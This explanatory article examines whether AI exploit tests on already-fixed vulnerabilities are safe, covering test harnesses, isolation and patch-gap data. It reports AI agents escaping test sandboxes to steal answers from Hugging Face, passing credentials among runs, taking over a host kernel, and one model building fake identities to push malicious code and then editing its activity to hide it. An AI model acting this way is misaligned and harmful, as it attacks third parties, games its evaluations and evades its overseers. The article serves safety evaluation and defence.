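# Is it safe to test AI models on exploits for already-fixed vulnerabilities, and to publish the results?

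## What is an n-day exploit test, and why is it called safe?

An n-day exploit test measures how well an AI model can attack software. The testers pick a security flaw that the software's makers have already fixed, give the model a copy of the software from before the fix, and ask it to write code that uses the flaw to break in. University groups, security firms and AI developers such as Anthropic run these tests, largely because a model that can write such code lowers the skill an attacker needs. Many testers argue that using only fixed flaws keeps the tests safe. The argument is plausible, but it depends on whether "fixed" means that a repair exists or that the computers at risk have received it.

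### Bugs, fixes and exploits

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid. A vulnerability in a web browser might let a page read files on the visitor's computer. One in a kernel, the core of an operating system, might let an ordinary user take over the whole machine. The software's maintainers fix the mistake with a patch, which is a change to the code. Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared international catalogue so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

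A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability with a fix that some systems have not installed. The n is the number of days since the vulnerability became public. A bug can therefore count as an n-day on the day its fix comes out, when almost nobody has installed it, and it remains one as long as any unpatched machine is running. A system's patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and that system installing it.

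Papers use the terms "n-day" and "one-day" loosely. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark of browser-engine bugs, uses "N-day" and "1-day" for the same tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes "one-day" bugs as "disclosed but unpatched" when it reports an early study in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of them, while GPT-3.5 and commercial scanners exploited none. Read literally, that description includes bugs for which nobody has written a fix, and a tester who used those could not argue that the test was safe because a fix existed.

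A patch fixes a flaw in a program but also shows where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the software before and after the change, which is called patch diffing, and work back from the altered code to the mistake. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, calls the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Source code makes the comparison easier, but attackers don't need it. For 21 Windows kernel patches, the researchers gave their models only compiled files, the output of standard tools for reconstructing code, and Microsoft's public notices. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, still built eight exploits that gave a low-privilege user full control of the system.

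After finding the mistake, an attacker still has to make use of it. A proof of concept is an input that triggers a vulnerability, usually crashing the program, without giving the attacker control. An exploit is code that uses the vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own code. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it.

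An attacker gets from one to the other by combining primitives, which are building blocks such as the ability to read or write memory at a chosen address. One primitive is seldom enough, because modern software has mitigations, which are general defences that make bugs harder to exploit. For instance, many kernels load at a random place in memory each time the machine starts, so an attacker who can write to any address first needs a way to read memory to find out which address matters. Browsers add a sandbox, a walled-off area meant to keep a web page's code away from everything else.

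Lee and Brumley measured the gap between a proof of concept and an exploit. They took 41 bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scored models on 16 abilities in five tiers. In order, the tiers are running the faulty code, triggering the bug, building primitives inside V8's sandbox, building primitives that reach beyond the sandbox, and taking control of the program. Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general release, triggered 24 of the 41 bugs and built primitives inside the sandbox on 12, but never got beyond the sandbox in the standard set-up. Mythos Preview triggered 37 and ran its own code on 18. Counting only crashes would have made the two models look much closer than they were.

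### How a test runs

The Firefox part of the study by Xiao and colleagues shows the usual steps. They chose 18 security patches for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and kept only bugs whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days. For each bug, they supplied two builds of SpiderMonkey, one from the release before the fix and one from the release with it. The model worked in a container, a closed-off software environment, with a command line and a text editor but no internet connection. It received the patch, the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating. The researchers withheld the maintainers' test for the bug, the text of the security advisory and the input the original reporter used to trigger the bug, because any of these might have revealed the answer.

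An automatic grader ran each proof of concept on both builds and accepted it only if the old build crashed and the repaired one did not, which rules out a crash from an unrelated bug. For exploits, the researchers put a random secret in a file that JavaScript inside the engine has no permitted way to read. The model passed if its code could read the secret on the old build but not on the repaired one. Each model had three tries at every bug. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 bugs and exploits for eight, the earliest in just under an hour.

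The harness is the software that gives a model its tools and target, runs the test and grades the result. The transcript is the full record of the model's reasoning, commands and code. Harnesses differ in how much they reveal to the model and how strictly they grade. Lee and Brumley also give the model the patch, including any test that came with it. Their grader repeats the checks for primitives and control in three rounds with the memory rearranged, so an exploit that relies on one lucky address gets no credit.

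However the harness works, a successful run leaves the tester with a working exploit. How dangerous the exploit is depends on the target. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker targeting real users would still have had to get past the full browser's defences. The Windows exploits, by contrast, ran on a complete copy of Windows Server 2025.

### The claim, and the warning beside it

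The clearest statement that n-day work is safe dates from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of zero-days, but more than 99% of them had no fix yet, and describing how it exploited them would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore used old, fixed bugs as stand-ins in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

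The researchers gave the model 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities reported in 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick out the ones that looked exploitable. It picked 40. For each of these, they asked it to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user administrator access, and let it use additional vulnerabilities where one was not enough. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The researchers described two of the exploits in detail, both of which the model had written without human help after the opening prompt.

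One of the two exploits starts from a bug that lets a user change single bits of kernel memory outside the permitted area. The other starts from a bug that reveals one byte of memory the kernel has already released, and uses a separate bug to gain control. Both end with administrator rights. The first cost under $1,000 in computing and took half a day; the second cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Carlini and colleagues say that they are not kernel developers and may have explained some details wrongly, but they are very confident that the exploits work, because running them gives administrator rights. They are less sure how much the model remembered. In a few Linux cases it referred to walkthroughs that other people had published, but they doubt that memory explains these two exploits, because the model wrote equally sophisticated ones for new bugs.

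They write that old bugs let them show the model's abilities "in a safe way". Each bug had been "patched for over a year", so they thought publishing the walkthroughs would add no further danger. They also say the exploits need NET_ADMIN, a Linux permission to change network settings, which they describe as a non-default configuration that most hardened machines disable.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities from university researchers working with AI companies, requires less. According to its ethics statement, every vulnerability was fixed "upstream", in the original project from which other companies take code for their own products, before the researchers included it, so the dataset "does not pose an immediate risk to the software ecosystem". The statement sets no minimum age for the fix, and the word "immediate" does not rule out later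 risk.

In the passage where they call their demonstration safe, Carlini and colleagues also warn that n-days are in some ways "the more dangerous case" compared with zero-days. Everyone knows that the bug exists, the patch points to it, and only the time an attacker needs to turn the patch into an exploit delays mass exploitation. Xiao and colleagues repeated the warning two months later. This danger is the other reason for the Linux exercise, which shows how little time and money it now takes to turn a patch into an exploit.

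The two statements are compatible if they are about n-days of different ages. The warning applies to a bug whose fix has just come out, when attackers are rushing to write an exploit and defenders are rushing to install the fix. The reassurance is about three bugs from the autumn of 2024, two in one walkthrough and one in the other, whose fixes had been out for about a year and a half by April 2026. Someone who holds both views must think that publishing becomes less dangerous as a fix ages, either because most systems may have installed it by then or because the attackers who wanted an exploit may already have one. Carlini and colleagues mention only the age of the fixes, not which reason they have in mind. The difference matters because one reason can hold without the other. Attackers may learn nothing new from a walkthrough of an old bug that is still open on many machines, or a bug may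 be fixed almost everywhere without an exploit ever having been public.

In their own definition, they write that n-days cause harm because these vulnerabilities remain exploitable on the many systems that have not applied the fix. "Patched for over a year" describes how long the fix has been available, which is only some evidence that machines have installed it. "Patched upstream" is weaker evidence, because an upstream Linux fix must still pass through the companies that distribute Linux or build it into devices, and then through whoever maintains each machine.

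A recent test shows how little a fix can mean at the start of its life. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, worked with security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but had not yet shipped to users. They used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer, at a cost of about $1,000 in computing per version. These bugs would have met ExploitGym's condition, because the original project had fixed them, and yet users of the current release were still exposed. (The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a vulnerability that nobody had published.)

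The NET_ADMIN requirement supports the safety claim regardless of the bug's age, but it protects some machines more than others. A Linux feature called user namespaces lets an ordinary process gain elevated permissions inside its own compartment. Wang and colleagues make access to this feature an on/off setting in their kernel tests, because allowing it exposes more of the kernel to attack. If an administrator leaves the feature open to every user, people who were never given NET_ADMIN on the machine as a whole may be able to reach a bug that requires it.

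### Two claims in one

The statement "n-day testing is safe" combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that running the test is safe, meaning that the model and the code it writes stay inside the harness and that nobody steals or misuses the testers' exploits. The second is that publishing is safe, meaning that what the testers release does not help anyone attack a system that still lacks the fix.

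The age of a fix matters mainly for publishing. It doesn't affect whether the container used for the test holds, so a tester who wants to show that the run itself was safe has to point to isolation, monitoring and control over who can reach the results. Those precautions matter more because testers often switch off the safeguards that normally stop a model from writing exploits, as Xiao and colleagues did with Anthropic's public models. Age still matters somewhat for the safety of a run, because an exploit that escapes or gets stolen does less damage if few machines still have the bug.

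The Linux exercise shows the difference between the two claims. More than half of 40 attempts succeeded, so there were at least 21 exploits, and Carlini and colleagues wrote up two. Their list included bugs from 2025, some of which may have had a fix for only a few months. The "over a year" argument applies only to the walkthroughs they published. Whether it was safe to make the other exploits depends on how Anthropic ran the test and stored the results.

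Ament and colleagues made their exploits while Firefox users were still exposed. They published a summary on 30 October, three days after a new Firefox release had fixed the unpublished vulnerability that their most recent attacks relied on. Judging whether it is safe to publish therefore requires looking at conditions on the day of publication, which may be very different from those on the day of the test.

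### What testers can publish

"Publishing the results" can mean anything from a single number to a program that breaks into a computer. Five kinds of material come out of a test:

- Scores report how often a model succeeded. A total over many bugs identifies none of them, but a score can also be a verdict on a single named bug. The security firm Anyday gave GLM 5.3 the advisories and patches for hundreds of fixed bugs, and Anyday Security's *No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) announces a free public list of which ones AI could turn into a weapon.
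- Prose write-ups explain how an exploit works without supplying a program that runs. They range from a few sentences about what the attack achieves, as in the summary by Ament and colleagues, to the two Linux walkthroughs, which go through the attack stage by stage.
- Exploit code is the program itself. Proofs of concept belong here too, though they stop short of control. Anyday Security offers its working code only to defenders whose identity it has verified, while its verdicts are open to all.
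- Test environments contain the vulnerable software, the tools and the harness with its grader. Lee and Brumley released all their code and containers, and Cheng and colleagues released the harness and dataset of SCONE-bench, a test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency).
- Transcripts record everything the model thought, typed and tried, including the dead ends. Lee and Brumley published those of the eight publicly available models they tested, a set that leaves out Mythos Preview.

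These materials overlap. The transcript of a successful run normally contains the exploit code and the reasoning that led to it, so withholding the code achieves little if the tester posts the transcript. A test environment need not include an exploit, but it gives its user a vulnerable target and a grader that reports when an attack has worked. In Lee and Brumley's tests, one publicly available model, GPT-5.5, exploited one V8 bug far enough to run its own code, with the help of OpenAI's coding tool. A detailed walkthrough can give a skilled reader most of what the code would, though not always a program that works on other systems. Carlini and colleagues note that recompiling the kernel with different settings would probably break the specifics of both their Linux exploits, so an attacker targeting a different build would have to adapt them.

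## Can an n-day test do harm while it is running?

An n-day test can do harm while it is running, and at least one has. In July 2026, OpenAI models working on ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. All the bugs in ExploitGym had fixes, but those fixes didn't protect Hugging Face because the models broke in through other weaknesses.

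### How a run can reach the outside world

The most obvious way a test can do harm while it is running is through a network connection. A model under test normally has a command line, and with internet access it can send traffic to any machine that accepts connections. Testers often leave some access open because the model may need to download software to build an exploit. If the model can't reach the internet directly but can reach an internal server that does, the test's isolation depends on how secure that server is.

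Shared software is another route, and it matters most for kernel bugs. A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the network, but all the containers on a machine use the kernel of the host, the computer they run on, and that kernel keeps them apart. If a tester asks for an exploit of a Linux kernel bug and nobody has installed the fix on the host, any code the model runs in its container runs on a kernel with the same bug. If the exploit works there, the model controls the host, along with the other tests, passwords and network links on it. The exploit may need changes first, since the host and the target seldom run identical builds, but a model that could write the exploit may well be able to adapt it.

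A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a kernel exploit that succeeds inside one takes over only that kernel. To reach the host, the model needs a separate flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine and keeps it apart from the host. Such flaws exist, so a virtual machine reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. It also doesn't stop the model from reaching other machines over an open network connection.

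The choice between a container and a virtual machine matters less for some targets, such as SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. A SpiderMonkey exploit lets a script run machine code with the engine's permissions, but in Anthropic's Firefox test, the model could already run machine code from a command line in the same container. A kernel exploit gives the model new access because it breaks the container's isolation.

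A run can also lead to harm after it ends, because successful exploits remain in transcripts, logs and grading folders, where someone can steal them or accidentally publish them.

### The isolation that testers use

Wang and colleagues, who built ExploitGym, run each agent (a model together with the software that lets it act) in a container. Outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that allows connections only to a short list of addresses. The list covers the public repositories of Ubuntu and Python software and the tools needed to build V8. The proxy also makes it harder for the model to look up answers on the web.

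In ExploitGym's 193 Linux kernel tasks, each connection to the target gets its own virtual machine, so the exploit attacks a kernel that nothing else depends on. But the agent works in a container that shares the host's kernel, so the host needs to already have the fixes for the bugs in the test.

Xiao and colleagues kept their Firefox container offline, and in the Windows tests they ran the model's code in a virtual machine as a low-privilege user with no network access. To grade an exploit, they recompiled the code and ran it on a fresh virtual machine that the model had never used. This mainly guards against cheating, but it also ensures that grading doesn't happen on a machine the model has taken over.

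Lee and Brumley had a harder problem with cheating, because models in ExploitBench can call the grader as often as they like. They let the model write to only one folder and disabled the functions through which a submission could read the grader's secrets. After each run, a program searches the records for eleven kinds of problem, such as attempts to touch protected files or to write directly to the channel that carries the results. Their audit of 615 runs found agents that probed the grader, sought higher privileges or tried to write outside their folder, and the protections blocked them. These agents seem to have been trying to raise their scores, but an attempt to escape could begin with the same steps. Because the audit takes place after a run, it can confirm that the protections held but can't stop a run in which they fail.

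### The escape from ExploitGym at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. The company had been running ExploitGym on its own systems to measure its models' capabilities, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal server that fetched and stored packages for them. They reached the internet through that server.

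According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents in an ExploitGym run took over the package server on 26 June through a vulnerability that the server's maker did not know about. An alert the next day led staff to the run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. The server failed on 4 July after days of heavy activity by the agents. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and a day later agents were reaching the internet through it again.

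Over the following days, the agents collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and combined them with vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents in separate runs also used OpenAI's package server to leave one another messages, tools and stolen credentials, so a discovery in one run could spread to others. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

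The models were trying to cheat. They guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks and went to fetch them. The test's design contributed to this. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every bug in ExploitGym, and they acknowledge that some may be impossible to exploit. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Those made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. Other n-day tests can have the same problem, because a bug that crashes a program isn't always exploitable.

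The incident also included a real case of the shared-kernel danger. On 19 July, agents noticed that the host's Linux kernel had a recent, publicly known vulnerability. They fetched a public exploit, adapted it, and took full control of the host. The attack on Hugging Face had already ended, but control of the host gave the agents a way into the systems connected to it. OpenAI now requires high-risk code from models to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around them.

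An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, did most of the damage, so the case applies less to ordinary models. It is still relevant to them because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, also took part without its usual safeguards, and one agent running it executed code on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI later found that the rate at which its models attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in its products. A tester who removes these to measure a model's full ability therefore needs stronger isolation than an ordinary user does.

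### Tests with an open internet connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, also had an incident that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. They deliberately left internet access on, partly so the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

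In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

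When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Even so, AISI could not be certain when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 pursued the attack, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*.

The UK case is good evidence about open internet access during offensive tests, because the agents used a connection that was already there and did not break out of AISI's virtual machines. It is much weaker evidence about n-day tests. The exercise used a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent has to find its own way to a protected piece of data, and the attack on the open-source project relied on deceiving people, not on an old software bug. AISI also says it saw only a small number of events under very specific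 conditions and can't tell how likely they are elsewhere.

One cause of this behaviour could easily recur in an n-day test. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, which fits what OpenAI found with ExploitGym. Such tasks can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

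A model can also get internet access by mistake. Anthropic describes four incidents in exercises built by an outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but a configuration error had left the connection open. These were not n-day tests but capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

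Anthropic later re-ran the Mythos 5 case from points partway through, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real targets.

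Anthropic did not notice the four incidents as they happened. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth, from January 2026, until it found more transcripts in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, the group that publishes its research on exploits, and found no other case as serious. That result is some of the best evidence that tests can stay contained when the isolation works. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

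The two companies' findings on monitoring differ. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic tried a similar monitor on its own incidents, but it missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted a claim in the model's reasoning that everything around the model was a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. All these results come from replaying incidents that the companies already knew about, so they may overstate how well the monitors would detect something new.

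### What a test leaves behind

OpenAI's models also stole stored test material in the Hugging Face break-in. They took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. They also downloaded a private 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark of known bugs that supplied many of ExploitGym's tasks, and placed encrypted pieces of another private CyberGym archive in a public dataset. The models were looking for answers, but a human attacker who wanted ready-made material on hundreds of bugs would have reason to look in the same places.

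Material that agents leave behind in one run can also help agents in the next. On 19 July, agents powered by a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. In the UK incident, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents followed them. Wiping the machine between runs would not have removed material that the agents had stored elsewhere.

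Access to a model can leak as well. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI incident database entry with a machine-written summary, records that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor. In one respect this is worse than a leak of finished exploits, because a model can also write exploits for bugs that nobody has worked on yet.

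### Whether the fix makes the run safe

If an n-day exploit gets out, it can't harm a machine that has the fix, which is an advantage over a zero-day exploit. But the fix protects only the people who have installed it, and only from that one exploit.

A model may also exploit bugs other than the one it was assigned. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 captured the secret on 210 tasks but used the assigned bug on only 120 of them. Mythos Preview captured it on 226 and used the assigned bug on 157. In the other successful runs, the models broke in some other way, often through a more useful flaw they found near the assigned one. Those other flaws may not have been fixed, even though the assigned bug has.

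Installing every patch for ExploitGym's bugs would not have protected Hugging Face in OpenAI's test, because the models used other people's credentials and unknown vulnerabilities in two companies' systems. Only better isolation at OpenAI or stronger defences at Hugging Face would have prevented the break-in.

A tester can make the run safer by installing the fixes on the host. Before starting a set of kernel tasks, the tester can check the host's kernel for every bug in the set and for other publicly known ones. The check has to include the others because the agents that took over OpenAI's host used a kernel bug they had noticed themselves.

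## How long do systems stay vulnerable after a fix exists?

Office computers typically get a fix within two weeks of its release. Servers and network equipment often go months without one, and some machines never get it. In 2025 data on vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, 9% of cases on company machines were still unfixed a year after a public warning. A tester who calls a bug "fixed" may mean that the source code has been changed, that the affected machine has been repaired, or any of several stages in between, and each stage adds delay.

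### From a change in the code to a repaired machine

In an open-source project such as Firefox, anyone can read a fix as soon as the developers add it to the public source code, but ordinary users wait for the next release. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait was 19 days, which they describe as fast by industry standards. Mozilla recently began releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, which should shorten the wait, but Ament and colleagues were still able to build exploits from unreleased fixes this autumn.

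Windows users don't face this delay, because Microsoft keeps its source code private. It normally publishes the repaired files and a short notice about each bug together, on the second Tuesday of the month. Users can therefore start installing the repaired files on the same day that attackers can start comparing them with the old ones.

Many companies build other people's code into their products, and updating one product doesn't fix the others that share its code. Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, also runs in other browsers and in desktop apps that carry their own copy of it. Updating Chrome doesn't fix those copies, which stay vulnerable until each developer adopts the fixed version and ships an update. On an Android phone, a Linux fix may have to pass through Google, the chip supplier and the phone's manufacturer before the owner can install it.

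Spring4Shell is a 2022 vulnerability in a framework that developers build into their own Java programs. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, by Qualys, a security firm whose scanners look for unpatched software on its customers' machines, reports that the median time to fix it was 49 days and the average was 266. The average is much higher than the median because a minority of systems stayed vulnerable for a very long time. Both figures include the time developers took to adopt the repaired framework and the time owners took to install the updated programs.

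Installation takes days even when it is automatic. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this relatively fast. A computer that has downloaded a fix may keep running the old code until someone restarts it. Similarly, Firefox downloads updates in the background, but the user has to reopen the browser to apply them.

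Servers and network equipment stay vulnerable much longer than office computers. Qualys compared 52 vulnerabilities and found that the median times to close those in office computers and their programs were consistently under 14 days. The median was 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 for one in Oracle's WebLogic application server, and 232 for one in IOS XE, the operating system on much of Cisco's network equipment. The people who run these systems often have to get a change approved, schedule downtime and install the update by hand. Xiao and colleagues mention similar obstacles for industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, whose owners may have promised uninterrupted service or may depend on the manufacturer to change the built-in software.

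Some machines never get the fix. Once a manufacturer stops supporting a device, it usually stops turning upstream fixes into updates, so the owner has nothing to install. In other cases the update exists but nobody applies it. Qualys suggests several reasons, including old system designs, confusion over who is responsible for a machine, and limits on when staff may change a critical system.

### What the remediation figures measure

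Much of the data on patching delays concerns the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA adds a vulnerability when it has evidence that attackers are using it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the US telecoms company, covers November 2024 to October 2025. According to its summary, the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), organisations fully remediated only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43.

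If organisations fully fixed only 26% of these vulnerabilities, the 43-day median presumably covers only the ones they fixed, so it isn't the time in which half of all the vulnerabilities get fixed. The 43 days may also start some time after the fix came out. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, which gives the number of organisations as more than 13,000, quotes the full report's description of the figure as the time for a vulnerability "to be fully patched by detection", which suggests that the count starts when a scan first finds the vulnerability.

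Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for Verizon's report and published a longer analysis of them. Qualys counted each vulnerability on each machine as a separate instance and tracked every instance, including those nobody fixed. In the year to October 2025, 68.1% of instances were still open a week after CISA added the vulnerability to the catalog. The share fell to 35.0% after 28 days and 9.0% after 364. All three figures were higher than the previous year's 60.0%, 27.0% and 5.1%.

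Qualys also gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, compared with Verizon's 43. Most of the difference is probably because Qualys counts each instance of a vulnerability separately, while Verizon measures how long it takes to resolve the vulnerability fully. Suppose a company finds a vulnerability on 1,000 machines, repairs 990 of them on day nine and repairs the last ten on day 43. The median repair time is nine days, but full resolution takes 43. If the company never repairs the last ten, the vulnerability is not fully remediated, even though 99% of its instances are closed. This would also explain how organisations could close 91.1% of instances in Qualys's data while fully remediating only 26% of vulnerabilities in Verizon's.

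Verizon and Qualys both link the decline to a heavier workload. The median organisation had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to patch in 2025, up from 11. In Qualys's records, the number of instances grew 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, while the median closing time stayed at nine days. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a Qualys summary, Abbasi (2026) argues that only automated patching can close the gap, not extra staff or tools. Qualys sells automated patching, so that conclusion deserves some caution, but the counts don't depend on it.

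The 9% figure may be too low for computers in general. The counts come from organisations that scan their machines for missing patches, so they are unlikely to include forgotten home routers or old phones. They also cover only vulnerabilities that CISA has told people to fix urgently. Owners have less reason to hurry over other bugs, including many that testers might choose, although a single update often fixes both kinds.

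The data are also more than a year old. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that they predate the recent surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Software makers have since begun to release some fixes faster, but AI is also finding more bugs, so owners have more updates to install.

### What the age of a fix reveals

A simple example shows why it matters so much whether some machines never get patched. Suppose that 100,000 machines have a bug on the day its fix comes out, and that their owners patch half of the remaining machines every 43 days. (The example borrows Verizon's median as a convenient speed, although the real figure measures something narrower.) After 43 days, 50,000 machines are still vulnerable, and after 86 days, 25,000. A year contains about 8.5 of these periods, so the number left after a year is

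100,000 × (1/2)^(365/43) ≈ 280.

If a tenth of the machines never get the fix and owners patch the other 90,000 at the same speed as before, about 250 of the 90,000 are still unpatched after a year. With the 10,000 that never get the fix, the total is about 10,250. The tenth is an assumption, but it is close to the 9.0% of instances that Qualys found still open after 364 days.

The table compares both versions with Qualys's 2025 data, scaled to 100,000 instances. Qualys counts days from the KEV listing, not from the fix's release, so the comparison is approximate.

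| Days | Half patched every 43 days | Same, but a tenth never patched | Still open in Qualys's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 63,700 | 67,300 | 35,000 |
| 91 | 23,100 | 30,800 | 20,600 |
| 182 | 5,300 | 14,800 | 13,400 |
| 364 | 280 | 10,250 | 9,000 |

Real owners patch faster at first than those in the example, but then patching almost stops. Between day 280 and day 364, the share of open instances in Qualys's data fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%. A fix's age is therefore a good guide to exposure in the first three months and a much weaker one after that. When Carlini and colleagues published their Linux walkthroughs, the fixes were about a year and a half old. At that age, the steady version of the example leaves about 15 machines vulnerable, while the version where a tenth are never patched leaves about 10,000.

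To tell the cases apart, a tester needs to know how many machines will never get the fix, and that number varies. In Qualys's data, the share of vulnerability instances still open after 364 days was 18.0% in the first year, when the KEV catalog was new, and 7.3%, 5.1% and 9.0% in the next three years.

How long systems stay vulnerable also depends on the software. Follina, a 2022 vulnerability in a Windows support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document, affected the kind of computer that owners patch fastest. The average organisation in Qualys's data had about 400 vulnerable machines. About 170 were still vulnerable 23 days after Follina became public, 65 after 91 days and 15 after a year. The data cover more than 6,000 affected organisations, so the total after a year would be around 90,000 machines.

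Qualys also multiplies the number of vulnerable machines by the number of days they stay open, to measure how much opportunity attackers had. For Follina, the average organisation built up about 6,200 of these machine-days in the first 23 days after disclosure and about 14,600 afterwards. More than two-thirds of the exposure after disclosure came when most of the machines already had the fix.

Network equipment is likely to stay vulnerable longer than a browser that updates itself. A year after release, a browser fix has probably reached nearly every user. If the median device takes 232 days to be patched, as with the Cisco flaw, a year-old fix may have reached only somewhat more than half of devices. A tester arguing that an old bug is safe to write about therefore needs evidence about that product, such as a count of how many people run each version.

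### The US government's new deadlines

Governments can require owners to install fixes sooner. CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, replacing a more uniform approach to patching with deadlines that depend on risk. One reason it gave was that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

The deadline for each vulnerability depends on four yes-or-no questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities.)

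- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalog?
- Can people the agency has no reason to trust reach the system over a public network such as the internet?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to running the exploit?
- Does the exploit give total control of the software, or reveal everything on the system? If not, CERT/CC classes its impact as partial.

The answers combine as follows. "Check" means that the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

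| Reachable by the public | Automatable | Impact | In KEV | Not in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and check | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and check | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
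| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The directive binds civilian agencies in the executive branch of the US federal government. According to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, it exempts national security systems and those run by the intelligence agencies. It doesn't bind contractors directly, but agencies have to check that their contracts allow them to comply. Private companies, hospitals and home users don't have to follow it, though CISA encourages others to adopt similar rules.

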